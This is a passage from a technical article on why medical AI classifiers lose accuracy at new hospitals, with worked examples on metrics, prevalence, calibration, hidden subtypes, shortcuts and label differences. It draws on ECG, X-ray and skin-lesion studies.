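| 3 | yes | smaller or gone | small |
| 4 | yes | smaller or gone | substantial |
| 5 | yes | remained | substantial |

At hospitals 1, 3 and 4, most of the gap seems to come from the mix of patients. At hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients became less similar to the development data, then jumped for the least similar tenth. The other four hospitals could still use that model if they had a way to flag such patients. Hospital 4 has many of them, so it would ideally adapt the model before using it.

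Predictions were worse for dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. Part of this gap may reflect these patients' higher risk, because the Brier score tends to rise with the death rate. Even a model that predicted every patient's true risk would score 0.03 for patients with a 3% risk and 0.09 for those with a 10% risk. But AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate in this way, also differed between similar and dissimilar patients.

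The remaining gap at hospital 5 is harder to explain. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that 2.7% of its patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals, and that matching raised the figure only to 2.8%. They suggest that P(Y|X) may differ there, so that patients with the same recorded characteristics have a different risk. That is possible, but the lower death rate can't explain the gap by itself, because it would normally improve the Brier score. Hospital 5 also had only about 45 deaths among its 1,672 patients, so the difference in death rates could be due to chance.

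The matching is only approximate. Each weight is the patient's similarity to the development data divided by their similarity to the external data. This equals the density ratio only if the similarity scores are proportional to the densities, and scores based on an autoencoder's reconstruction error may not be.

### When the division is unreliable

Reweighting can't make up for missing patients. Suppose only 1% of the clinic's 1,000 patients were hard cases, compared with 60% at the hospital. Each of the ten hard cases would have a weight of 60, and the estimate of expected accuracy would be about as precise as one from 28 unweighted patients. If the clinic had no hard cases, reweighting couldn't estimate accuracy on them, however many easy cases it had.

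Poor overlap is common in image data. When a classifier can identify the source of almost every X-ray, its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so most development patients get almost no weight and a few get a very large one. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the weights from a small set of features or from recorded variables such as age, sex and severity, but the weights then correct only for differences in those features or variables.

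Any important variable that nobody recorded will distort the result. In the knee example, if the records did not show which patients were hard cases, or anything related to how hard a case was, every patient would have a weight of 1. The expected accuracy at the hospital would still be 0.90, and the whole drop of 0.16 would look like a change in P(Y|X), as it did in the Maryland example.

Cai and colleagues' method also needs a metric that averages a separate score for each patient, such as accuracy or the Brier score. It does not apply directly to F1, which combines counts from the whole dataset, or to AUROC, which compares pairs of patients. Sensitivity for one disease is an average over the patients who have it, so a hospital with enough of these patients could in principle divide up a drop in sensitivity using only their data.

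Finding the source of the unexplained part of the drop takes more labels than measuring the total drop. To decide whether the knee model's accuracy on hard patients is 0.60 or 0.64, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for those patients specifically. With 100 such diagnoses and an observed accuracy of 0.60, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.69, which includes both values. The diagnoses must also follow the clinic's definition of infection. Otherwise, some of the 0.06 may come from a difference in labelling, which reweighting patients can't remove.

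## Why can the class that loses most change with the metric?

When a model reports several diagnoses, the one whose performance seems to drop most can depend on the metric. In a 2026 test of a model that reads ECGs, the largest drop was for ST/T change when measured by AUROC, for infarction by F1, and for normal ECGs by sensitivity.

### One frozen ECG model at two sites

In *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues (2026) trained a network on PTB-XL, a public collection of ten-second ECGs. The network gives each recording a separate probability for each of five labels: normal, myocardial infarction (heart attack damage), ST/T change (an abnormality in the part of the trace where the heart recovers after each beat), conduction disturbance (a fault in how the electrical signal spreads) and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). A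 recording can have several labels.

PTB-XL is divided into ten parts. The team trained the model on eight, chose thresholds on the ninth and kept the tenth, with 2,158 recordings, as the internal test set. For each class, they tried every threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest F1. The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.39 for normal traces to 0.79 for conduction disturbance. They then ran the model on 15,931 recordings from Ningbo First Hospital in China without changing the model or the thresholds.

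Each cell below gives the PTB-XL figure first and the Ningbo figure second.

| Class | Share of recordings | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.6% → 39.5% | 0.940 → 0.887 | 0.914 → 0.856 | 0.941 → 0.736 | 0.777 → 0.901 | 0.773 → 0.829 | 0.849 → 0.779 |
| Infarction | 25.5% → 5.5% | 0.924 → 0.918 | 0.824 → 0.444 | 0.740 → 0.915 | 0.914 → 0.756 | 0.747 → 0.180 | 0.743 → 0.301 |
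| ST/T change | 24.1% → 42.7% | 0.932 → 0.846 | 0.825 → 0.768 | 0.825 → 0.793 | 0.890 → 0.762 | 0.705 → 0.713 | 0.760 → 0.751 |
| Conduction disturbance | 23.0% → 29.4% | 0.920 → 0.906 | 0.838 → 0.817 | 0.732 → 0.696 | 0.934 → 0.909 | 0.767 → 0.761 | 0.749 → 0.727 |
| Hypertrophy | 12.1% → 4.0% | 0.824 → 0.885 | 0.470 → 0.359 | 0.630 → 0.805 | 0.850 → 0.793 | 0.367 → 0.140 | 0.463 → 0.238 |

ST/T change loses 0.086 of AUROC, more than any other class, but only 0.01 of F1. Infarction's AUROC changes by just 0.006, which could easily be chance, while its F1 falls by more than half. Hypertrophy's AUROC rises, but its F1 falls by nearly half. Across all classes, macro AUROC falls from 0.908 to 0.889, which suggests that the model transferred well, but the drop in macro F1 from 0.713 to 0.559 suggests that it did not.

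Hypertrophy is the rarest class in both datasets. Infarction is common in the development data and rare only at Ningbo.

### How prevalence changes precision and F1

Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence together determine precision:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all recordings that the model flags correctly. The denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly.

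Of 1,000 PTB-XL recordings, about 121 show hypertrophy and 879 do not. The model finds 76 of the 121 and wrongly flags 132 of the 879, so its precision is 76/208, or 0.37. Of 1,000 Ningbo recordings, only 40 show hypertrophy. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would find 25 of them and wrongly flag 144 others, for a precision of 25/169, or 0.15. F1 would fall from 0.463 to 0.240, close to the 0.238 measured at Ningbo.

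The next table repeats this for every class. The two middle columns are calculations from the published tables, not results that Tassaddiq and colleagues report. One combines the PTB-XL sensitivity and specificity with Ningbo's prevalence, and the other does the reverse.

| Class | F1 on PTB-XL | Only prevalence changes | Only sensitivity and specificity change | F1 at Ningbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
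| Normal | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.779 |
| Infarction | 0.743 | 0.461 | 0.697 | 0.301 |
| ST/T change | 0.760 | 0.837 | 0.624 | 0.751 |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.749 | 0.774 | 0.696 | 0.727 |
| Hypertrophy | 0.463 | 0.240 | 0.488 | 0.238 |

For infarction, how much of the loss each change explains depends on which is applied first, as it did for the easy and hard knee patients. If prevalence changes first, it accounts for 0.28 of the 0.44 lost, or 64%. If sensitivity and specificity change first, they account for only about 0.05, and prevalence accounts for the other 89%. For hypertrophy, the new sensitivity and specificity raise F1 by 0.02 at PTB-XL's prevalence but lower it very slightly at Ningbo's, so the order also determines the sign of their effect.

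The class that loses most can change with the metric because the harm from lower specificity depends on how many true cases there are compared with false alarms. At PTB-XL's prevalence, 255 of every 1,000 recordings show an infarction, and the fall in specificity for infarction adds about 118 false alarms. At Ningbo's prevalence, only 55 of every 1,000 recordings show one, and the same fall adds about 149 false alarms.

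ST/T change kept its F1 because two large effects nearly cancelled. It was much more common in the Ningbo data, which alone would have raised F1 to 0.837, but the model's poorer sensitivity and specificity brought it back down to 0.751. The class that loses the most F1 therefore depends on the prevalence used to calculate it. With prevalence held at Ningbo's level throughout, infarction still loses the most (0.160). With prevalence held at PTB-XL's level, ST/T change loses the most (0.136), and all five classes fall in the same order as by AUROC.

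The same reversal can occur between groups of patients at one hospital. Ningbo patients under 60 had a higher macro AUROC than older patients (0.902 vs. 0.863) but a lower macro F1 (0.531 vs. 0.550). A likely reason is that some of these diseases are rarer in younger people.

### A fixed threshold can land elsewhere on the curve

The model's sensitivity for infarction rose from 0.740 to 0.915 while its specificity fell from 0.914 to 0.756, and prevalence does not explain these changes. AUROC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every infarction score at a new hospital were 0.10 higher than before, AUROC would stay the same. But the threshold for infarction is 0.62, so the model would also flag every patient who would previously have scored between 0.52 and 0.62.

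*The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) warns that a good AUROC in two groups of patients can hide such a shift. It also recommends checking how much sensitivity and specificity change when the threshold moves slightly, because a threshold on a steep part of the curve is fragile even without a shift.

Infarction at Ningbo fits this description. The model flagged 24% of the recordings without an infarction there, compared with 9% in PTB-XL, and it also flagged a larger share of the true infarctions. The frozen threshold therefore corresponds to a more lenient point on what may be almost the same ROC curve. If the Ningbo curve passes through the PTB-XL point, a higher threshold would restore the PTB-XL sensitivity and specificity and raise F1 from 0.30 to 0.46. Different curves can have the same area, though, so someone would have to check this on Ningbo's data. Even with the higher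 threshold, F1 would remain far below the 0.743 on PTB-XL because infarction is rarer at Ningbo.

Normal traces showed the opposite change, with lower sensitivity and higher specificity. For ST/T change, both figures fell, so the threshold's position can't fully explain the results. The model separated these recordings less well, as the lower AUROC also indicates.

Whether the more lenient point is bad for patients depends on how many false alarms a hospital would accept for each infarction found. At Ningbo the model raised about 4.6. If a hospital would accept up to nine, the net benefit calculated from the published counts is 0.025 at Ningbo, compared with zero for flagging nobody and −0.050 for flagging everybody. On PTB-XL it is 0.181, compared with 0.172 for flagging everybody. The model therefore improves on the best simple rule by more at Ningbo (0.025) than on PTB-XL (0.009), although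 its F1 there is less than half as high. If the hospital would accept only four false alarms per infarction, the net benefit at Ningbo is negative and flagging nobody would be better.

F1 can't make this distinction because it doesn't include how serious the hospital considers each type of error. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 metrics by two criteria. A metric should on average be best when the predicted probabilities are correct, and it should either leave out the seriousness of errors or account for it properly. Only F1 failed both. In their example, a model for ovarian cancer underestimated risk in 894 women. Recalibration improved the model's probabilities but markedly lowered F1 at the chosen threshold.

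AUROC also doesn't account for the relative harm of different errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that AUROC can be read as accuracy averaged over different class balances, which explains why it is robust to changes in prevalence. But a hospital usually has one prevalence and its own view of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, and AUROC doesn't let it set the two separately.

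### Calibration worsened most for the two rarest classes

Tassaddiq and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the predictions for each class into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of its recordings that had the diagnosis. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of recordings in each bin. It rose from 0.080 to 0.329 for infarction and from 0.216 to 0.339 for hypertrophy, but changed by less than 0.04 for the other three classes.

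The calibration error does not show the direction of the mistakes, but here the infarction rate makes it possible to infer it. Only 5.5% of the Ningbo recordings had an infarction label, so underestimates can contribute at most 0.055 to the error, and the rest must come from overestimates. The average predicted probability of infarction must therefore have been between 27% and 38%, five to seven times the true rate.

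Part of the problem probably began in training. To stop the common classes from dominating, the team weighted each class's positive examples by the ratio of negative to positive examples, which was 1.2 for normal traces and 7.1 for hypertrophy. A network that fits such data perfectly predicts the true odds multiplied by the weight, so a recording with the average risk of hypertrophy, about 12%, would get a probability of about 50%. The PTB-XL results are consistent with this explanation, because the classes rank in the same order by calibration error as by weight. When a class is rarer at the new site, the gap between 50% and the true rate widens.

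The model's outputs are poor estimates of risk, as measured by the Brier score (lower is better). Giving every Ningbo recording a 5.5% probability of infarction would score 0.052, while the model scored 0.216. For hypertrophy, the same comparison gives 0.038 and 0.197. Even on PTB-XL, the model scored 0.159 for hypertrophy, worse than the 0.107 from assigning everyone the average risk. The outputs rank patients well, so a doctor could use them to decide which recordings to read first, but should not present them to a patient as probabilities.

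### Exclusions and label mapping at Ningbo

The team left out 54% of the 34,905 recordings in the Ningbo collection because they had no diagnosis that the team could map to the five classes. A similar rule removed only 2% of PTB-XL. A hospital that installed the model would also run it on recordings like the ones left out, and any infarction it reported on a recording correctly labelled with something else would be a false alarm.

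These exclusions affect the comparison between classes. If none of the excluded recordings show ST/T change, it makes up 19.5% of the whole collection, compared with 42.7% of the recordings tested and 24.1% of PTB-XL. At 19.5% prevalence, with the sensitivity and specificity measured at Ningbo, F1 for ST/T change would be about 0.57 instead of 0.75. The rise in prevalence that protected its F1 may therefore come from the choice of recordings rather than from Ningbo's patients. On the same assumptions, precision for infarction would fall from 0.18 to 0.09. These figures are rough because the model's specificity on the excluded recordings could be higher or lower.

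The mapping is another source of uncertainty. The team matched one Ningbo code to the normal class, five to infarction, five to ST/T change, eleven to conduction disturbance and three to hypertrophy. If doctors at Ningbo recorded old infarctions less consistently than those who labelled PTB-XL, some of the model's apparent false alarms would be correct. This would lower specificity and precision, as would a shift in the scores. Cardiologists could distinguish the two explanations by rereading a sample of the flagged recordings. If the three hypertrophy codes cover only clear cases, the gain in AUROC may reflect an easier test.

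### Early cancer at one image in a hundred

Researchers can also set the prevalence in a test deliberately. The RARE25 competition on Barrett's oesophagus used a ratio of one cancerous image per 100 normal ones. Its test collection held 23,176 normal images and 3,232 cancerous ones. To reach this ratio, Jaspers and colleagues kept all the normal images and drew a small random sample of the cancerous ones, and they repeated the draw 1,000 times.

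The main metric was precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the cancerous images. The winner among eleven teams, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUROC of 0.920 and a precision of 0.320 on the full collection. At the realistic ratio, its median precision was 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for every cancerous image found, and no team reached 0.04.

Prevalence explains nearly all of this gap. A precision of 0.320 on the full collection means that the program wrongly flagged about 27% of normal images, and the same error rate at the realistic ratio gives a precision of 0.033.

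The winning program also depended on the metric. IMSY had the highest precision at 90% sensitivity in 60% of the random draws, and a University of Tokyo team ranked first in 30%. By AUPRC, the Tokyo team ranked first in 58% of draws and MEDAI, a South Korean team, in 40%, leaving almost none for IMSY. Yet IMSY had the best AUPRC on the full collection, at 0.822. Changing the share of cancerous images was enough to change which program ranked first by AUPRC.

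The scoring makes the results look more certain than they are. Every draw used the same normal images, so the reported intervals leave out chance variation in the images that can cause false alarms. The metric also uses the test labels to set the threshold for 90% sensitivity. A hospital using a threshold fixed in advance might detect more or less than 90% of cases, as the ECG model did with infarctions.

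### The dispute over AUPRC for rare classes

Because of results like these, many researchers recommend AUPRC for rare diseases. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, argue that AUROC can look misleadingly high because patients without the disease dominate it. Their example is a commercially approved program that detects unexpected blood clots in the lungs. It has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, but at a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of its alarms are false.

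*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* makes a similar case with HER2, a protein that some breast tumours overproduce. A classifier using features from the foundation model TITAN predicted HER2 status from tissue slides with an AUROC of 0.743 but an AUPRC of 0.453, about twice the 0.211 expected from guessing. The study recommends reporting AUPRC alongside AUROC, and sensitivity, specificity and precision at the chosen threshold.

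The opposing argument is that AUPRC depends on the test set's class balance as well as the model's ability. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. With the score distribution within each class held fixed, AUROC stayed constant and AUPRC changed drastically. At one point on the curve, with the same sensitivity and specificity, precision was 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%.

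Richardson and colleagues also found that subtracting the AUPRC expected from guessing, which equals the prevalence, or dividing by it, does not remove the effect of prevalence. For example, the AUPRC for infarction fell from 0.824 to 0.444 at Ningbo. Subtracting the prevalence still gives a loss, from 0.57 to 0.39, but dividing by it gives a large gain, from 3.2 to 8.0 times the guessing level. AUROC hardly changed, so neither adjustment measures how the model's ranking of patients changed.

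McDermott and colleagues object to AUPRC even for comparing models on a single dataset, because it gives extra weight to errors among the highest-scoring patients. In cancer screening, the threshold is usually low and the patients the model misses have low scores, so the corrections that would find them raise AUPRC the least.

They also show that AUPRC can favour patient groups in which the disease is more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the disease, and the researchers repeatedly chose the best of several random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the group with more disease and made it worse in the other. The effect was milder on four real datasets, and the results were mixed where prevalence differed little between groups.

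AUPRC seems to be popular partly because papers repeat the claim that it is better for imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without citing a source. They still recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing which molecules to test in an expensive experiment. They also don't object to reporting both AUPRC and AUROC.

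Van Calster and colleagues are stricter and advise against AUPRC for medical models because it ignores the patients whom the model correctly clears. They also reject Richardson and colleagues' suggestion to calculate AUROC only over the part of the curve with few false positives, because they think the cut-off for that part has no basis in the costs of a decision. They recommend AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease.

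The critics have the stronger case on comparisons between hospitals, where a change in AUPRC can't be interpreted without knowing how prevalence changed. Klontzas and colleagues are right that a hospital needs to know how many alarms will be false, but their blood-clot example calculates that number from sensitivity, specificity and local prevalence, without AUPRC. Similarly, in the HER2 example, the TITAN classifier found only 8% of HER2-positive cases at its default threshold of 0.5, which a hospital couldn't have learned from its AUROC of 0.743 or its AUPRC of 0.453.

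## Why do some diseases become harder to recognise at a new site?

At Ningbo, the F1 score for infarction fell, but its AUROC hardly did. ST/T change had a different problem, because its AUROC fell and neither a new threshold nor a correction for prevalence could restore it.

AUROC does not depend on how common a disease is, but it does depend on which patients have the disease and who the other patients are. Suppose the disease has several subtypes and the patients without it are of several kinds. Because AUROC is an average over pairs of patients, it can be written as:

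AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ rⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here sᵢ is the share of the disease's cases in subtype i, and rⱼ is the share of the other patients of kind j. Aᵢⱼ is the chance that a random case of subtype i scores higher than a random patient of kind j. A disease's AUROC can therefore fall because the mix of cases changes (s), the mix of other patients changes (r), or the model separates the same kinds of patients less well (A). It can also fall because the new site uses a different labelling rule, which moves some patients into or out of the disease group.

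### More lookalikes among the other patients

Suppose a model ranks melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, above ordinary moles 95% of the time but above irregular, harmless moles only 75% of the time. At the development hospital, 20% of the non-melanoma lesions are irregular moles and the rest are ordinary ones, so AUROC is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.91. A specialist clinic sees moles that have already worried another doctor, and 60% of its non-melanoma lesions are irregular. With the same model and the same melanomas, AUROC there falls to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.83.

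If this is the cause, nearly all the extra false alarms will be irregular moles, and the model won't miss more melanomas than before at a fixed threshold. The clinic can check by calculating AUROC against each kind of mole separately. If the model still scores 0.95 and 0.75, the irregular moles explain the whole drop.

*NeuroPlast* describes a model trained on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images, and tested on BCN20000, a collection from Barcelona. Its sensitivity for melanoma fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. A change in the mix of other lesions can't explain this drop, because sensitivity is calculated only from the melanomas. That mix did change. Moles made up 75% of the non-melanoma images in HAM10000 and 44% in BCN20000, while basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, rose from 6% to 29%, according to class counts in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning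 Models* (2026). But something about the melanomas, their images or their labels must also have differed. Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether the model separated melanoma from other lesions less well or gave every lesion in BCN20000 a lower melanoma score.

### Hidden subtypes and milder cases

A single label can cover subtypes that look quite different, and a model that performs well on average can perform poorly on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and severity. The model found 98.1% of them, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 "cervical" ones, which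 run through the neck of the thigh bone.

A model that detects subtle fractures less reliably than obvious ones would perform worse at a hospital that sees mostly subtle fractures, even if it did as well on each subtype as before. The additional errors would be missed mild cases, and false alarms would not increase. To test for this, doctors can grade severity at both sites and compare the model's performance within each grade. If performance within each grade does not drop at the new site, the mix of cases explains the loss.

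That comparison is impossible when the development data did not contain the form of the disease seen at the new site. Training a second model on local cases can then help explain the original model's errors. If the local model does well, the cases were unfamiliar to the original model but not especially hard, as with the bowel-cancer slides from Graz in Azizi and colleagues' test. If the local model also does badly, the cases are probably harder to recognise, or their labels are unreliable.

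The subtype of an abnormality can affect how easily a model recognises it. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. The association remained after adjusting for breast density, race and age.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest three ways to find disease subtypes that a model recognises poorly. Experts can list subtypes in advance and label the test cases accordingly, reviewers can look for a subtype that recurs among the model's errors, or an algorithm can group cases by the network's features and compare error rates between groups. An expert's list can omit an important subtype, and a reviewer can overlook a rare one. The algorithm works only if the network's features separate the subtypes, and often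 they don't.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises testing each relevant subset, which requires records of what belongs to each one. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that hospital records miss some image properties that cause errors. Grouping images by network features may miss these properties too.

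### Shortcuts tied to one disease

Zech and colleagues had warned about the chest-tube shortcut, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured it in a model trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest tube, whereas about 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a tube and 0.77 for cases without.

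If both groups are compared with the same patients without a collapsed lung, these figures give an overall AUROC of 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. The published overall figure is 0.87, so the comparison groups may have differed. In an emergency department where only 10% of collapsed lungs already have a drain, the overall AUROC would be 0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.77 = 0.79.

A model that relies on chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung should miss cases without a drain and raise false alarms when a patient has a drain for another reason. Its performance on diseases unrelated to drains should not change. Digitally erasing the drain from the image and checking whether the score falls is a better test of this shortcut than comparing cases with and without a drain, because the treated lungs may also have collapsed further and be easier to recognise. Rafferty and Rajan give a similar example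 from the Stanford data, where pacemakers and defibrillators can act as a proxy for chronic heart disease.

### Few and uniform training cases

A model trained on few cases of a disease may never see some of its forms. A random internal test set probably won't contain many of those forms either, so testing reveals the gap only at a hospital where they are more common. A thousand cases from one ward may leave a larger gap than a hundred from twenty hospitals, because the variety of cases can matter more than their number.

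If this is the cause, the missed cases should look different from the training cases, and models trained with different random seeds should often disagree about them. Cohen and colleagues found that models trained on different chest X-ray datasets agreed poorly on uncommon labels. This fits the explanation, but different labelling rules could also produce such disagreement.

A more direct test is to cut a common disease's training cases to the number available for the rare one and retrain the model. If performance on the common disease then drops as much at the new site as it does on the rare disease, scarcity is a plausible cause. Repeating the test with the same number of cases from a single ward or scanner would show whether less varied training cases make the drop worse.

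A rare class is not necessarily hard to recognise, even at the original site. In *MelanomaNet* (2025), dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth, made up less than 1% of the images. The model recognised 31 of the 36 dermatofibromas in the test set (86%), compared with 75% of melanomas, which had many more training images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the same in a model trained to separate normal from abnormal bone X-rays. AUROC was 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal class, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is easy to see, but joint degeneration can be subtle, and only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal in the dataset.

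### Signs that a new device blurs or leaves out

A device can also remove the visual sign a model uses to detect a disease. Rafferty and Rajan warn that the reduced resolution of public chest X-rays can hide small nodules and fine lung markings. An enlarged heart would probably still be visible. A device that loses fine detail should therefore reduce performance most for diseases with small or faint signs.

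Some portable ECG devices record only one lead, or view of the heart, while hospital machines record twelve. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tested eight models using only lead II. All eight had a higher AUROC for heart rhythms in the Chapman dataset than for the five broad diagnoses in the PTB-XL dataset, which include infarction and hypertrophy. RELAY, which had the best average across all the classification tests, scored 0.94 on Chapman and 0.78 on PTB-XL. This makes sense because an irregular rhythm usually appears in every lead, while damage to one part of the heart may appear in only some. But the two results come from different datasets, so the missing leads may not explain the whole gap.

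To isolate the effect of the new device, researchers can delete the leads it lacks from the development recordings, or shrink the development X-rays to its resolution, and see which diseases the model recognises less well. Recording the same patients on both devices is an even better test. Retraining can help if the sign of a disease only looks different on the new device, but it can't recover information the device never recorded.

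### Labels that mean different things

Models recognise some diseases poorly at a new site because hospitals do not agree on what the label means. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues compared how well 18 chest X-ray labels transferred between datasets. Infiltration, a loose term for something abnormal in the lung tissue, transferred worst, particularly between the NIH and Spanish datasets. For pneumonia, the model trained on NIH images did poorly on other datasets. Models trained elsewhere did poorly on the NIH images but well on other hospitals' images.

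Cohen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a difference in labels, not in images. They argue that if only the images had changed, it would be surprising for more than half of the labels to transfer well while the rest gave erratic results. This argument is not decisive, because a blurrier image could hide nodules without obscuring the outline of the heart.

Cohen and colleagues have stronger evidence from relabelled images. Two other projects had relabelled some of the NIH images, so only the labels differed. Agreement with the original labels was generally poor for positive findings, with an F1 as low as 0.10 for pneumonia. Part of that disagreement came from the mapping, since one project had labelled lung opacity, a broader category that Cohen and colleagues also counted as pneumonia. Even so, no model can agree with both sets of labels when they conflict on the same image.

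If a disease is harder to recognise at the new site because the two sites label it differently, a doctor at the development hospital should agree with the model on many of its false alarms. A model trained at the new site should also do badly at the old one. The most direct test is to relabel a sample of images from each site using the other site's labelling rule.

Cohen and colleagues advise against retraining on local data, because the model may simply learn the hospital's labelling habits. This is a good objection if the local labels are careless, but it is less convincing if doctors at the hospital treat patients according to the local definition.

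Better labels can also make performance appear to improve at a new site. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) evaluates two networks trained on the NIH images, whose labels software had extracted from reports. The test images came from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, and panels of radiologists had labelled all of them. In Hanoi, average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893 for one network and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the other. At Stanford, the averages over eight findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 and from 0.844 to 0.803.

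Chapagai and colleagues suggest that cleaner labels explain the rise in Hanoi. But the Stanford labels also came from panels, so other differences must matter too. All the Hanoi X-rays and 62% of the NIH test images were taken from back to front, while 84% of the Stanford images with a recorded view were taken from front to back.

### Do rare diseases lose the most?

Many researchers expect recognition of rare diseases to worsen most at a new hospital, because the model had fewer examples of them to learn from. "Rare" could mean rare in the development data or rare at the new site, and a disease's prevalence often differs between the two. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* reports that melanoma makes up 11% of the HAM10000 skin collection, 1% of another and 31% of a third.

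The most recent CXR-LT competition, on rare findings in chest X-rays, did not measure the loss in performance at a new site, because its training and test images both came from the Spanish PadChest collection. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell consistently as findings became rarer. The second-placed team's average precision, a way of calculating AUPRC, was 0.74 for common findings, 0.46 for rare ones and 0.33 for very rare ones. However, AUPRC tends to fall with prevalence anyway, and the winning team's score rose to 0.83 for the very rare findings, some of which had a perfect score of 1.

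A second part of the competition did use an outside site. Three teams had to recognise six findings without training labels for them, first on 305 PadChest images and then on 79 NIH images. Average precision was higher on the NIH images for all three teams, but AUROC rose for only one and fell for the other two. The organisers had selected the NIH images to contain the six findings. Bulla, an air pocket in the lung, appeared in 27% of them and 5% of the PadChest images. Because none of the six findings had training labels, the comparison can't show whether findings with fewer labelled cases lose more.

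Oedema is better evidence that uncommon findings lose more performance at a new site. It was present in 2.2% of Chapagai and colleagues' NIH test images. On the Stanford data, its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.83 for one network and from 0.91 to 0.76 for the other, and both losses are much larger than the average over the eight findings. Pooch and colleagues had already found large losses for oedema and pneumonia, both uncommon in the NIH data, and almost none for "no finding".

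These two studies are not independent evidence, because both tested NIH-trained models on Stanford data. Oedema may also mean something different at the two hospitals, or affect very different patients. In Cohen and colleagues' data, oedema was marked positive in 0.3% of NIH images and in 42% of the Stanford images with a definite label for it. Across more pairs of datasets, they found that oedema was among the labels that transferred best, even though their NIH data contained only 82 positive images. Hernia, with 83 positive images, also transferred reasonably well. Infiltration had 3,604, more than any other NIH label, and transferred worst.

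*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the expectation. The researchers developed a chest X-ray model on 874,858 images from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok and tested it on 5,992 images from 13 other Thai hospitals. Several of them work for Perceptra, the company that makes the model. The table lists the findings from rarest to most common in the Siriraj data.

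| Finding | Share at Siriraj | Share at the 13 hospitals | AUROC at Siriraj | AUROC at the 13 hospitals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.05% | 0.8% | 0.986 | 0.992 | +0.006 |
| Oedema | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.000 | 0.987 | −0.013 |
| Tuberculosis | 3.3% | 18.0% | 0.983 | 0.945 | −0.038 |
| Mass | 3.6% | 1.6% | 0.999 | 0.975 | −0.024 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) | 4.3% | 2.0% | 0.998 | 0.983 | −0.015 |
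| Fluid around the lungs | 5.9% | 5.6% | 1.000 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| Nodule | 9.3% | 5.4% | 0.991 | 0.936 | −0.055 |
| Lung opacity | 19.4% | 12.7% | 0.991 | 0.960 | −0.031 |
| Enlarged heart | 24.3% | 12.8% | 0.994 | 0.963 | −0.031 |

Pneumothorax had only 472 cases at Siriraj, including those in the test set, yet it was the only finding whose AUROC rose. More common findings tended to lose more AUROC. The rank correlation between a finding's share and its loss is 0.53 using the Siriraj shares and 0.61 using those at the 13 hospitals. These results count against the idea that the rarest findings always lose most, but they do not show that common ones lose more, because with nine findings a correlation below about 0.70 could easily be due to chance.

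Nodules and masses are similar growths, but AUROC fell more than twice as much for nodules, which are smaller. This fits the explanation based on small or faint signs, and Chamveha and colleagues name small nodules as a remaining weakness. Atelectasis had the largest fall in sensitivity, from 91% to 67%, but its AUROC fell by only 0.015, so much of the drop in sensitivity probably reflects where the threshold lies.

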